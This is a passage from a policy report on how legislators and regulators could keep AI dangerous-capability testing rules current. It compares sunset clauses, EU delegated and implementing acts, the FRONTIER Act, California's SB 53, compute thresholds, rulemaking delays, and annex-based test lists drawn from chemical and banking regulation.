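The successor still had a capacity problem. In July, FedRAMP (2026), the US government programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, counted 285 products under review and another 234 in laboratory testing. It told companies to either use a new product before it was approved or keep the old one, and to record either choice as a risk. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) gives the example of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Version 3.5, which included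 protection against future quantum computers, came out in April 2025 and received its certificate about 19 months later.

If a regulator took 19 months to approve each new scaffold, each would probably be out of date before anyone could use it for a required test. The risk is greater if only approved methods count. NIST treats encryption without a certificate as no protection, which makes sense when a hidden flaw could expose secret data. But in a capability test, a high score from an unapproved scaffold is still good evidence of what the model can do, provided the testers check the answers. A testing law should accept such evidence immediately and require formal approval only for methods that a company wants to use to show its model is safe.

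A sunset for the invented clause could copy the overlap between the two encryption standards and avoid the gap in the European case:

> The amounts and the scaffold in this clause expire after 12 months. If no replacement is in force by then, the developer must keep testing, using methods that elicit at least as much capability as the expired ones.

With this wording, a deadlock would not end the duty to test. A developer could keep using the old method or switch to a better one, and running version 2.0 would no longer break the law. But the minimum would stay the same, and a developer that wanted a low score would have no reason to exceed it. To raise the minimum every year, somebody would have to start choosing new methods about six months after the previous ones took effect. A specialised agency could do this routinely more easily than a legislature could.

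## Can legislators let a regulator change the numbers?

A legislature that can't rewrite the invented clause every year can give an executive body the power to change specified parts of it, which is called *delegated amendment*. The legislature could keep the duty to test in the statute and let an agency change the 500 GPU-hours, the 10 attempts and the scaffold.

Letting a regulator change the rules should shorten the time between choosing a method and requiring it, which a sunset clause does little to reduce. But the power has to cover the words in the law that need updating, and the agency has to use it. No AI law has yet tested this approach with an elicitation method. The nearest case is the compute threshold, a fixed amount of training computation that European and American lawmakers use to decide which models to regulate.

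### What the European Commission may change

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows EU legislators to let the Commission supplement or amend "non-essential elements" of a law through a *delegated act*. The law must define the power's objectives, content, scope and duration. The legislators must settle the essential elements themselves, and according to the EU's Court of Justice these include political choices. A duty to test dangerous models is surely essential, but the number of attempts per task probably isn't, unless it is set so high that only the richest companies could afford to release a model.

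The AI Act contains four such powers over general-purpose models.

| Article | What the Commission may change or add |
|---|---|
| 51(3) | The compute threshold for "systemic risk", and the benchmarks and indicators that supplement it |
| 52(4) | The criteria in Annex XIII for designating individual models |
| 53(5) | Methods for measuring and calculating some of the quantities that companies document |
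| 53(6) | Annexes XI and XII, which list the documentation companies must keep or share |

The European Commission's *Article 97* page gives the conditions, as amended in July 2026. The Commission first consults experts from the member states. After it adopts a delegated act, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the deadline by three more months. An act adopted on 1 March would normally take effect in June, or in September if either extended the deadline. It can take effect sooner if both say they won't object.

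The Commission holds these four powers for five years from 1 August 2024. The powers then renew automatically for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the period ends. Either institution can also revoke a power at any time, though acts already in force remain valid. Unlike under a sunset clause, the Commission keeps its powers if the legislators deadlock.

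### Does any of this reach elicitation?

Article 55, which requires models to be evaluated with state-of-the-art methods, isn't on the list in Article 97. If the EU had written "10 attempts per task" into Article 55, the legislators would have to change the 10 to 200 themselves, because the Commission could not do it by delegated act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added delegated powers over other parts of the Act but left Article 55 as it was.

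The Commission's power over documentation comes closer. Annex XI already requires developers of systemic-risk models to describe their evaluation strategies in detail, including criteria, metrics and results, and to describe any adversarial testing. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the articles, shows that the Commission may amend this annex "in light of evolving technological developments". The Commission could probably require companies to record the number of attempts, the token limit, the scaffold version and how often the model solved each task.

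Such a record would be useful. In the earlier example of a release decision, it would have shown that ten attempts were too few. But a company could comply by recording that it made only one attempt per task. If the Commission tried to use the annex to require a minimum number of attempts, a developer would have a good argument that the Commission's power over documents doesn't extend to how tests are run.

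Paragraph 9 of *Article 56* allows the Commission to set common rules for carrying out Article 55, including its testing duty, if no code of practice was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) found the code inadequate. The Commission would set these rules by *implementing act*, which needs the support of a committee of member states but which the Parliament cannot veto. The Commission accepted the Code of Practice as adequate in 2025, so it has had no reason to use this power. Since July 2026 it has had to monitor the codes regularly and publish its assessment of them. A later finding that the Code had become inadequate might allow the Commission to use the power, although the reference to August 2025 makes this uncertain.

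The Commission can also evaluate a model itself under Article 92. *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a Portuguese government guide, lists the conditions and procedures for these evaluations among the matters the Commission sets by implementing act. The Commission could therefore specify strong elicitation for its own tests without changing what companies must do in theirs.

### The American routes

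In the United States, the usual way to let an agency change a number is *notice-and-comment rulemaking*. The agency publishes a proposed rule, invites and considers public comments, and publishes a final rule with its reasons. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that agencies can write more detailed rules than Congress, update them more easily and draw on deeper expertise, while a definition in a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court. Congress can combine the two approaches by putting a broad definition in the statute and letting an agency issue and update a more specific one.

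President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Department of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and to update them "as needed on a regular basis". Until Commerce set them, companies were to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, is the most developed proposal for a federal statute. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the sponsors, including Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give this official several ways to affect testing, although Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls the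 official's rulemaking authority "narrow".

Developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years and more than $50 million in revenue would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they assess whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for these frameworks, and would then review them at least once a year. The requirements might extend to a minimum number of attempts or a token limit. If so, the Under Secretary would have more direct power over elicitation than the Commission has through any delegated act under the AI Act.

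The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside assessor. To get a licence, the assessor would submit its proposed benchmarks and methods and a plan for updating them as models change. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence on finding that changes in technology had made the assessor's methods obsolete. An assessor that kept using version 1.0 of the scaffold after it became obsolete could therefore lose its business, whereas the tester under the invented clause has no reason to care whether that version still works. The weakness is that someone must first find that the methods are obsolete, which requires comparing them with better ones.

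California's SB 53 delegates much less. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers. It must consider, among other things, whether a company could tell in advance that the law would apply to it. The department can't change the definitions itself, so the 10^26 threshold stays until the legislature passes a new law. The review doesn't cover testing methods, which SB 53 leaves to each developer.

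California had considered a stronger form in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have let a state agency replace the compute threshold from 2027. If the agency hadn't adopted a regulation by then, the old number would have continued to apply. According to the Institute for Law & AI paper, the agency could have adjusted only the compute figure. A second condition, that training had cost more than $100 million, would have stayed fixed until the legislature changed it.

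| Law or bill | Who changes the compute threshold | Required review | Permitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | None on a fixed date | Up or down |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Under Secretary, by regulation | Every two years | Up only |
| SB 53 (California) | Legislature, after a recommendation | Every year from 2027 | Up or down |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | State agency, by regulation | None in the definition | Up or down |

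Two other federal bills are at opposite ends of the range. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (ETO AGORA, 2024) would have had Commerce send Congress recommendations every two years, much as California's department will do for its legislature. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives) would leave the choice of thresholds entirely to regulation.

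### The compute threshold as a test case

Lawmakers want to regulate models that could do serious damage, but that potential is hard to measure. A compute threshold uses a fixed amount of training computation as a proxy, because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. A company can estimate how much computation it will use before training starts, and the estimate doesn't depend on anyone's skill at testing. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using the threshold only to find models that deserve a closer look, for example through capability evaluations, and says regulators should update it and add other measures over time.

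Such a number can become too low or too high. It becomes too low as computing gets cheaper and more companies cross the threshold, including some whose models are nowhere near the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. For a threshold that stayed at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, its median forecast was only 14 to 16 new models a year. Epoch AI likewise concludes that regulators will have to either cope with many more models or raise the threshold.

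At the same time, better methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that the first, general stage of training accounted for 90–99% of a model's training computation when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely more on other techniques, such as training on another model's outputs, and the rules often don't count the computation these use.

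In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier. He also wrote that public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high. A regulator relying on those estimates would have thought the threshold covered models that fell below it.

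SB 53's duty to publish a report with each new frontier model doesn't apply to these models, however capable they are. Anthropic may still publish reports on them voluntarily, and a company that has trained even one model above the threshold still needs a framework. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 may well cover many of them.

No legislator or regulator is known to have responded to Kaplan's post, but it appeared only on 4 December. The first official opportunity is the California department's report, due by 1 January 2027. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so a change in California would not necessarily carry over to them.

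#### What the Commission did with its power

The Commission has been able to change the EU threshold since August 2024, and Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reads Article 51(3) as a duty to do so when necessary. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex in July that the Commission would brief member states in September on its plan for an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposed regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups.

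In February 2026 the Commission still listed the review among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But it had moved the criteria for systemic risk to a list of less urgent items. By April it had not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Article 51 still sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026.

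The full legislature moved faster. The Commission proposed its "Digital Omnibus" amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, and the Parliament and Council adopted them in July 2026, rewriting dozens of provisions in under eight months. By then, the delegated power over the threshold had gone unused for about three times as long. The legislators hurried because many of the Act's duties would otherwise have begun on 2 August 2026, before the technical standards for them were ready. Article 51(3) has no such date. The Commission must act "when necessary", and nothing happens if it doesn't. The amending law did set a deadline for another delegated act, requiring the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where certain product rules can replace parts of the AI Act.

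Leaving the number alone might still have been the right decision. Raising it to 10^26 would have pleased France and Germany, but it would have removed most of Anthropic's 2026 models from the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission could have designated those models one by one under the Act's other criteria, but that takes more work than applying a number. But outsiders can't tell whether the Commission weighed this and decided to wait or never considered the question, because Article 51(3) doesn't require it to publish a decision to leave the number unchanged.

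#### A threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the conclusion with reasons. But *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the official could only raise the thresholds, not lower them. The official would also have to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are mostly a reason to lower the compute threshold.

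Suppose that every year better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability. The longest permitted gap between reviews is two years, and a new threshold can't take effect until 180 days after publication. Over those two and a half years, the computation needed to match a model trained with 10^26 operations would fall to 10^26 / 2^2.5, or about 1.8 × 10^25. To keep covering models of that ability, the threshold would have to fall by more than 80%, but the bill doesn't let the official lower it.

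This restriction is defensible because lowering the threshold would impose duties on companies that Congress hadn't chosen to regulate, which is arguably a decision for elected legislators, while raising it only relieves companies of duties. But the argument assumes that the main danger is a rule that covers too much, and Kaplan's figures suggest that a threshold of 10^26 already covers too little. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties of their own on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier models, so California could not make up for a federal threshold that was too high.

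For an elicitation rule, a limit on direction would work the other way round. An agency that could only raise the number of attempts from 10 could make testing stricter but never relax it. This would guard against pressure from developers, but it would require unnecessary attempts when a later model solves every task on its first try.

### How long does an agency take?

Rulemaking is quicker than legislation in principle, but the evidence on how much quicker is mixed. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, traced the history of 16 rules at several agencies. The rules took between about one year and nearly 14 years, and averaged about four. The 16 weren't a random sample, so the average can't be applied to rules in general.

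Thomas McGarity explained such delays in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992). Congress and successive presidents had required agencies to do more and more analyses, and courts had examined the technical basis of rules more closely. Agencies responded by writing longer justifications or avoiding making rules at all. This problem is particularly worrying for elicitation, because an agency that has spent years defending a rule has little wish to reopen it.

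In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested this claim using rules that the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990. They found little sign that rulemaking had stalled, since the department kept issuing many rules and completed them fairly quickly. Richard Pierce, a specialist in administrative law, replied that most of these rules were minor, while McGarity's complaint was about important and contested ones.

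Both sides may be right about different rules. Changing "10 attempts" to "50" looks like a minor update, and an agency with test results to justify it might make the change within a year. But if the change could stop a company from releasing a product, the company has a strong reason to submit long comments and then sue. One to two years seems a reasonable guess for an agency that prepares well, though a lawsuit could make it take much longer.

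The last stage alone takes months. In the EU, a delegated act is normally open to objections for three to six months, and a new threshold under the FRONTIER Act would take effect after 180 days. By the shortest estimate, a named scaffold stays useful for three months, so a new version could be out of date before the rule requiring it took effect. A token limit with a tenfold margin might last 8 to 22 months, so an agency that finishes its work within a year would have some chance of keeping up.

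### What American courts allow

Two recent Supreme Court decisions affect how Congress should write such a power. For forty years, under *Chevron* deference, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. The Court added that a statute may expressly give an agency discretion, for example to define a term or fill in details. A judge then checks that the agency has stayed within its limits and given adequate reasons.

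The Federal Communications Commission decides how much telecommunications companies must pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the challengers objected that Congress had given away too much discretion by setting no maximum. The Court upheld the scheme. It held that Congress didn't need to set a number because it had given the agency an "intelligible principle" by making clear what policy to pursue and where the agency's authority ended. The vote was six to three, so a future Court might be stricter.

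Under these decisions, an agency can still update a testing rule, provided that Congress plainly gives it that power. The FRONTIER Act's power to raise the compute threshold looks safe, because the bill states the number and the threshold's purpose. It is less certain that the power to set "minimum requirements" for frameworks extends to elicitation rules. If the Under Secretary used it to require 200 attempts per task, a developer could argue that Congress had authorised rules about what a framework covers, not about how to run each test. The court would not defer to the Under Secretary's reading of the Act.

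Another risk is the *major questions doctrine*, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic or political significance. Changing 10 attempts to 50 hardly qualifies, but imposing a requirement so demanding that it stopped the release of most new models might.

### Capture, accountability and neglect

The people who know most about elicitation work for AI developers or hope to. A regulator needs their help to choose good numbers, and it may come to see the problem as they do. Two contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, which illustrates how small the pool of experts is, though it isn't evidence of bias in their work. Governments can also apply pressure, as when France and Germany asked for a higher EU threshold to help their own companies.

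Regulators are also less accountable than legislators, but legislators keep some control over them. The Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act, and Congress can overturn an American rule by passing a resolution, which the president can veto. These controls guard against an agency doing too much, but not against one leaving a number unchanged for five years, which seems the more likely failure judging by the EU threshold.

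An understaffed regulator is more likely to neglect updating its rules. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The unit has to supervise the most advanced models from every company that sells them in Europe. The LessWrong post on the FRONTIER Act predicts that the Act's new office will also be unprepared and underpowered. To keep a rule up to date, an agency must run the better tests itself or pay someone else to run them, and that work is easy to postpone when companies are waiting for decisions.

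A legislature can make postponing it more costly. The invented clause could include a power like this:

> The agency shall set the amounts in this clause at the level needed to elicit the capabilities that a well-resourced attacker could elicit. By 1 March each year it shall publish a comparison of results under the current amounts and under stronger testing, and either change the amounts or explain why it has not. If it does neither, the number of attempts doubles.

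An agency that wanted to keep 10 attempts would have to publish results showing that additional attempts found little. A court could use the description of the attacker to see what Congress wanted and check the agency's choice against it. Doubling is a crude default, but attempts get cheaper over time, and developers who disliked it would have a reason to press the agency to finish its work instead of delaying it.

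The power leaves out the scaffold on purpose, because the agency would need another round of comments each time a better version appeared.

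## Can the technical detail sit in an annex or outside document that is updated more often?

A legislature could avoid a new round of public comments for every change of scaffold by keeping only the duty to test in the law and leaving the methods to a separate document. The invented clause would then become:

> Before releasing a model, a developer must test it for dangerous capabilities using the methods in the current elicitation annex.

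The 500 GPU-hours, the 10 attempts and the scaffold would all move to the annex. How much this helps depends on who may change the annex, how long a change takes, and whether a company that ignores the annex breaks the law.

### Annexes, guidance, codes and technical standards

An annex that a regulator updates can be as binding as the law it belongs to. Guidance gives a regulator's view of how to comply, but a company may do something else if it can show that it still meets its legal duty. A code of practice binds companies only as far as they agree to follow it. Technical standards are usually voluntary too, although EU law presumes that a company following an officially recognised standard meets the matching legal requirement.

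| Document | Who can change it | How long a change takes | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding annex | A regulator, often with a committee's approval | Months to years | Companies must follow it |
| Code of practice | Its drafters, with the companies' agreement | About ten months for the first EU code on AI | Helps a company show that it complies |
| Technical standard | A standards body | Usually years | Voluntary, but may create a presumption of compliance |
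| Guidance | The regulator alone | Weeks to months | None by itself, though officials may rely on it |

In general, the documents that are easiest to change bind companies least. For example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing body within NIST, published draft guidance in January 2026 on how to run automated benchmark tests of language models. CAISI could revise this guidance whenever its staff learned something new, but a developer that ignored it would not be breaking the law.

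The clause above is meant to get both advantages by making an easily changed document binding. Whether a legislature can do that depends on how the law refers to the document.

### Which edition does the law mean?

A *static reference* points to one dated edition of an outside document. If a better edition appears, companies must keep following the old one until somebody amends the law. A *dynamic reference* points to whichever edition is current. For example, a law could refer to "version 1.0" of a named scaffold (static) or to "the current version" (dynamic).

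US federal agencies generally cannot write a regulation that automatically follows the latest edition of an outside document. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2018) sets out when an agency may make an outside document part of a regulation by citing it instead of reprinting it. It limits each approval to a single edition and excludes "future amendments or revisions". To adopt a newer edition, the agency must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and amend its regulation.

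The Office of the Federal Register also presumes that an agency's own publications are unsuitable for incorporation by reference. An AI regulator therefore couldn't easily write an elicitation manual, cite it in a regulation and then revise it at will. If the Department of Commerce were the regulator, the presumption might even apply to a manual from NIST, which is part of the department.

These limits apply to agencies, not to Congress. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, many medicines are judged by the tests in the *United States Pharmacopeia* and its supplements, which a private non-profit organisation writes. The Act is therefore a precedent for letting an outside body keep a statute's test methods up to date.

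There are two main objections to dynamic reference. One is that a company could start breaking the law overnight because somebody revised a document its lawyers weren't watching. A compulsory notice period would largely solve this. The other is that the people making the change may be unelected, or may work for a private body with interests of its own. For example, a law requiring "the current version of Claude Code" would let Anthropic change the legal test for itself and its rivals every time it updated its product. Notice alone wouldn't solve this, so a public official would also need the power to block a change, and the law should probably not name a product owned by a company it regulates.

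### Europe's list of chemical tests

The EU has used an annex of test methods for chemicals since 2008. Its main chemicals law, REACH, requires companies to supply safety data, and the annex to Regulation 440/2008 describes how to run the tests. Most of the methods come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose member countries agree on common guidelines for testing chemicals.

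At first, the European Commission copied the methods into the annex in full. The original regulation fills 729 pages of the EU's Official Journal, according to FAOLEX's *Council Regulation (EC) No. 440/2008* (2008). Each new OECD guideline had to become a chapter of EU law in every official language.

Updating the annex took years. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/1390* (2019) added a skin irritation test that the OECD had revised in 2015 and a gene mutation test that it had revised in 2016. Until then, the annex contained the older versions, although companies could already read the revised ones on the OECD's website.

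In March 2023 the European Commission began listing OECD guidelines by title and year instead of reprinting them. ALTEX's *European Commission adopts further NAMs for REACH testing* (2023) reports that this ended the lengthy work of reproducing and translating each one. The Commission also wanted companies to adopt non-animal methods more quickly.

The OECD had published its newest methods on 30 June 2022, according to ESTIV's *OECD published 6 new Test Guidelines* (2022), so they reached the annex in about eight months. The next batch took more than 14 months. The OECD published it on 4 July 2023, and the European Commission added it to the annex through *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/2492* (2024), adopted on 23 September 2024. The latest update, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2025/2573* (2025), added methods from 2024.

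| Commission adopts update | How the annex presents methods | Date of OECD methods | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Full text | 2015 and 2016 | About 2½ to 4½ years |
| March 2023 | Title and year | June 2022 | 8 months |
| September 2024 | Title and year | July 2023 | Over 14 months |
| December 2025 | Title and year | 2024 | About 12 to 24 months |

The figure for 2023 covers only the newest methods. The draft list in the Council of the European Union's *Annex to the Commission Regulation* (2022) also included two snail tests from 2016 and three bee tests from 2017 that had never had a chapter in the annex. The snail tests had waited more than six years by the time the Commission adopted the final version.

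Listing methods by title saved time, but some of the delay had nothing to do with translation. The Commission needs the opinion of a committee of member states and sends its drafts to the Council. It sent the 2022 draft about five months before adopting it. The Council of the European Union's *Commission Regulation (EU) …/… of XXX amending Regulation (EC) No 440/2008* (2024) shows that the next draft arrived six months before adoption, and the Council of the European Union's *Annex to the Commission Regulation* (2025) again shows a gap of five months. A similar procedure for AI would take five or six months even if the regulator drafted each update on the day a new method appeared.

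#### Why every correction needs a new law

The new list still uses static references, because each entry gives the year of the guideline. When the OECD corrects a method, the Commission has to amend the annex to change the year. The 2024 update covered corrected versions of 14 methods already on the list, and the 2025 update covered seven.

Guideline 492, for example, uses laboratory-grown tissue similar to the human cornea to identify chemicals that don't need a warning about eye damage. The Commission listed the 2019 edition in its 2022 draft, the 2023 edition in its 2024 regulation, and the 2024 edition in its 2025 regulation. A dynamic reference would have avoided the two later changes.

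The European Commission also has to remove methods. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/735* (2017) deleted six tests because the OECD, which regularly reviews its guidelines to find scientifically obsolete ones, had cancelled its own versions. An elicitation annex would need the same kind of review, so that developers don't have to keep running a benchmark after models have learned its answers.

The delays may have done less harm than it seems, because companies didn't always have to wait for the annex. REACH also lets them use other international methods that the Commission or the European Chemicals Agency recognises as appropriate. An elicitation annex could likewise allow other recognised methods.

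#### Would the same delay be tolerable for AI?

Chemical tests change slowly. The OECD adopted its skin irritation test in 1981 and revised it in 1992, 2002 and 2015, about once every eleven years. A delay of about four years therefore left the EU with an old version roughly a third of the time. For AI, a delay of 14 months is longer than the highest estimate of a named scaffold's useful life, so the scaffold would be out of date before anybody had to use it. A token limit with a tenfold margin would be more likely to still be current when it took effect.

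The comparison also understates the delay for AI, because it counts only the time after the OECD publishes a method. By then, experts have already developed the test, compared results between laboratories and persuaded governments to accept it. AI has no equally established source of agreed elicitation methods, so a regulator wanting to refer to one would first have to create it or pay somebody else to do so.

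### Attack tests on banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires the more important financial companies to hire testers who imitate real attackers and try to break into their live systems, normally at least once every three years. The European Central Bank (ECB) had published a voluntary framework for such tests, TIBER-EU, in 2018.

DORA required Europe's financial supervisors to draft detailed rules in accordance with TIBER-EU. The Commission adopted them as a delegated act in February 2025, and they took effect in July. The ECB revised TIBER-EU early that year to match the new rules. Financial companies and authorities can use it as a guide to carrying out the tests.

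Changing the binding rules takes another delegated act, which involves a period for objections. The ECB can revise TIBER-EU without a delegated act, but the framework can't override the binding rules. TIBER-EU's main revision so far came almost seven years after the first version and followed a change in the law, so a document that is easy to update won't necessarily be updated often.

TIBER-EU may not have needed frequent revision, however. It mostly describes who takes part and what happens at each stage. The testers choose their attack methods for each test, using recent information about the groups likely to target that company. The binding rules require at least 12 weeks of active attack, but that number doesn't go out of date when criminals switch to new software. An elicitation annex that covered roles, stages and records would last longer than one that named a scaffold, but it would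 leave the developer more room to test badly. DORA limits that danger by involving the authorities in each test. They approve its scope, for example, and confirm afterwards that the company followed the rules.

### Who may revise the EU Code of Practice?

The EU already has an outside document on eliciting AI capabilities, the Code of Practice. Under the AI Act, the AI Office encourages and facilitates revisions "as appropriate", with no fixed date. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies would still have to sign any update. If the drafters made the elicitation rules stricter, a company that had signed only the old edition could refuse to sign the new one. The Commission could respond by finding the old edition inadequate, but that would be a drastic step over a technical detail such as a token limit.

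The first edition took about ten months to write, from the end of the first public consultation in September 2024 to publication in July 2025, two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May. The drafters received 427 submissions in that consultation, then 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Updating one appendix should take less time, though companies would probably argue harder over a short text that raised their testing costs than over most of a long text.

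The *Third Draft* suggested a faster route, in which the Code would refer to "dynamic sources of information", such as incident databases, technical standards and AI Office guidance, that companies could be expected to monitor and consider in their risk assessments. The draft also said that companies should interpret the Code in accordance with the AI Office's guidance on the Act. The AI Office could then explain what state-of-the-art elicitation involves, and update that explanation later, without asking companies to sign the Code again.

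Such guidance would have less force than a binding annex. A company that considered and rejected the AI Office's advice would not automatically be in breach, and according to the draft, even following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. But a company would find it hard to argue that its testing methods were state of the art if the AI Office had publicly described them as outdated. Such guidance may be the quickest way currently available under EU law to update elicitation requirements.

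#### What have the AI Office's workshops produced?

So far the AI Office has worked mainly on who should test models rather than how they should do it. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an online workshop on 15 July 2026 with experts from 19 organisations. At the workshop, the AI Office presented a draft system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and their independence from the developer. The experts suggested clarifications and raised concerns, which the AI Office answered in a written report on 21 October. It described the report as its current view, which may change as the field develops.

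Going from a workshop to a published position therefore took 14 weeks. That is much faster than the chemical annex, and about fast enough for a document on elicitation. The AI Office could probably have published recommended numbers of attempts and token limits in the same time if it had had the evidence.

A second workshop, in January 2027, may help to produce that evidence. The European Commission's *Call for participants* says it will cover *embedded evaluation*, in which independent testers have roughly an employee's access to a developer's models, staff and documents over an extended period. The AI Office has asked for views on whether these testers should see training data, incident records and models that the company uses only internally. It also asked what they should be free to publish and when a company may remove or delay information.

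Embedded testers could learn months before anyone outside the company that a new scaffold raises a model's score by 20 points. If their contract kept this secret, the regulator couldn't use it to update a public annex. A developer may have good reasons for secrecy, since a description of how to get dangerous abilities out of a model could help criminals. The regulator could publish the required amounts in the annex and share the most sensitive methods only with qualified testers.

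### Who could update an elicitation annex every few months?

Someone would have to keep testing new models with both the required methods and stronger ones. The computation is affordable. In the earlier release example, 50 attempts at each of 100 hacking tasks cost $50,000. Doing this with five models and two scaffolds would cost $500,000, or $2 million a year if repeated every three months. Other kinds of test would add to this cost, and biology tests that need laboratory work could cost far more per task.

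The Commission has the legal power to evaluate models itself, but staff and access are harder to find, and its small evaluation unit also has to supervise the companies. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports on an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the AI Act's most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about matters such as computing use and test results. Maintaining an annex would require the same capacity.

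AISI is probably the best qualified public body, because it has access to leading models and has already measured how scores change with the token limit. It is British, though, so the EU could use its published findings but not direct its work. CAISI also tests leading models, and depends largely on voluntary agreements with developers for access. METR has experience choosing scaffolds, but a small non-profit couldn't easily take on a permanent public duty. Developers have the most staff and the best access to their own models, but they have an interest in an easy test. China avoids the staffing problem by leaving the monthly updates of its question banks to the companies.

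The most practical solution may be for a regulator to pay one or more independent groups to run the comparisons, while keeping the final decision for itself. The law could say:

> The testing body must reissue the elicitation annex every three months and publish the results that justify each change, unless publication would create a serious risk. A new edition takes effect 30 days after publication unless the regulator suspends it. A developer may finish a test under the edition in force when the test began, and may use other methods that elicit at least as much capability.

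This gives companies notice and lets an accountable official stop a bad change, which answers the main objections to dynamic reference. In the United States, an agency couldn't create such a reference by regulation alone, so Congress would have to authorise it clearly.

If choosing and testing the methods took two months, they would be three months old when an edition took effect and six months old when the next one replaced it, for an average age of 4.5 months. The newest chemical tests in the EU's 2024 update were over 14 months old when the Commission adopted it and 29 months old at the next update, for an average age of about 22 months.

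On the estimates used here, updating the annex every three months would keep its attempt and token limits current, but might still be too slow for a named scaffold. The annex could instead require developers to try several scaffolds and report the best result, so that one bad choice wouldn't undermine the test. This would cost more, but the testing body would no longer have to guess which scaffold would suit future models.

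## Can a duty be written so that it needs less updating?

Reissuing an annex every three months takes staff, money and sustained attention from the regulator. A legislature could try to avoid much of that work by writing a duty that updates automatically. It might replace the numbers in the invented clause with formulas, so that the required effort changes with models and prices. Or it might leave the numbers out and require state-of-the-art elicitation.

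### A share of the training compute

One formula sets the fine-tuning budget as a percentage of the computation the developer used to train the model. If one GPU performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 1.4 × 10^18 an hour, the clause's 500 GPU-hours amount to about 7 × 10^20 operations. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is about 0.0007% of the training compute. The table shows what larger shares would require, at the earlier price of $4.50 per GPU-hour.

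| Share of training compute | Fine-tuning budget | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 7,000 GPU-hours | $31,000 |
| 0.1% | 69,000 GPU-hours | $310,000 |
| 1% | 690,000 GPU-hours | $3.1 million |

If the developer's next model uses ten times as much computation, the budget grows tenfold without any change to the law. But the formula fails when better training methods replace computation. Suppose they halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A testing budget set at 0.01% of training computation would then fall from 7,000 GPU-hours to 3,500 after one year and about 1,700 after two, for a model that is just as capable and just as dangerous. This is already a practical problem, as Anthropic's 2026 models showed.

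A developer could also shrink its budget by counting less of its work as training, for example by leaving out the computation that produced its training data. And the formula still measures GPU-hours, which are a poor guide to the result, as the experiments on gpt-oss showed.

### What an attacker could spend

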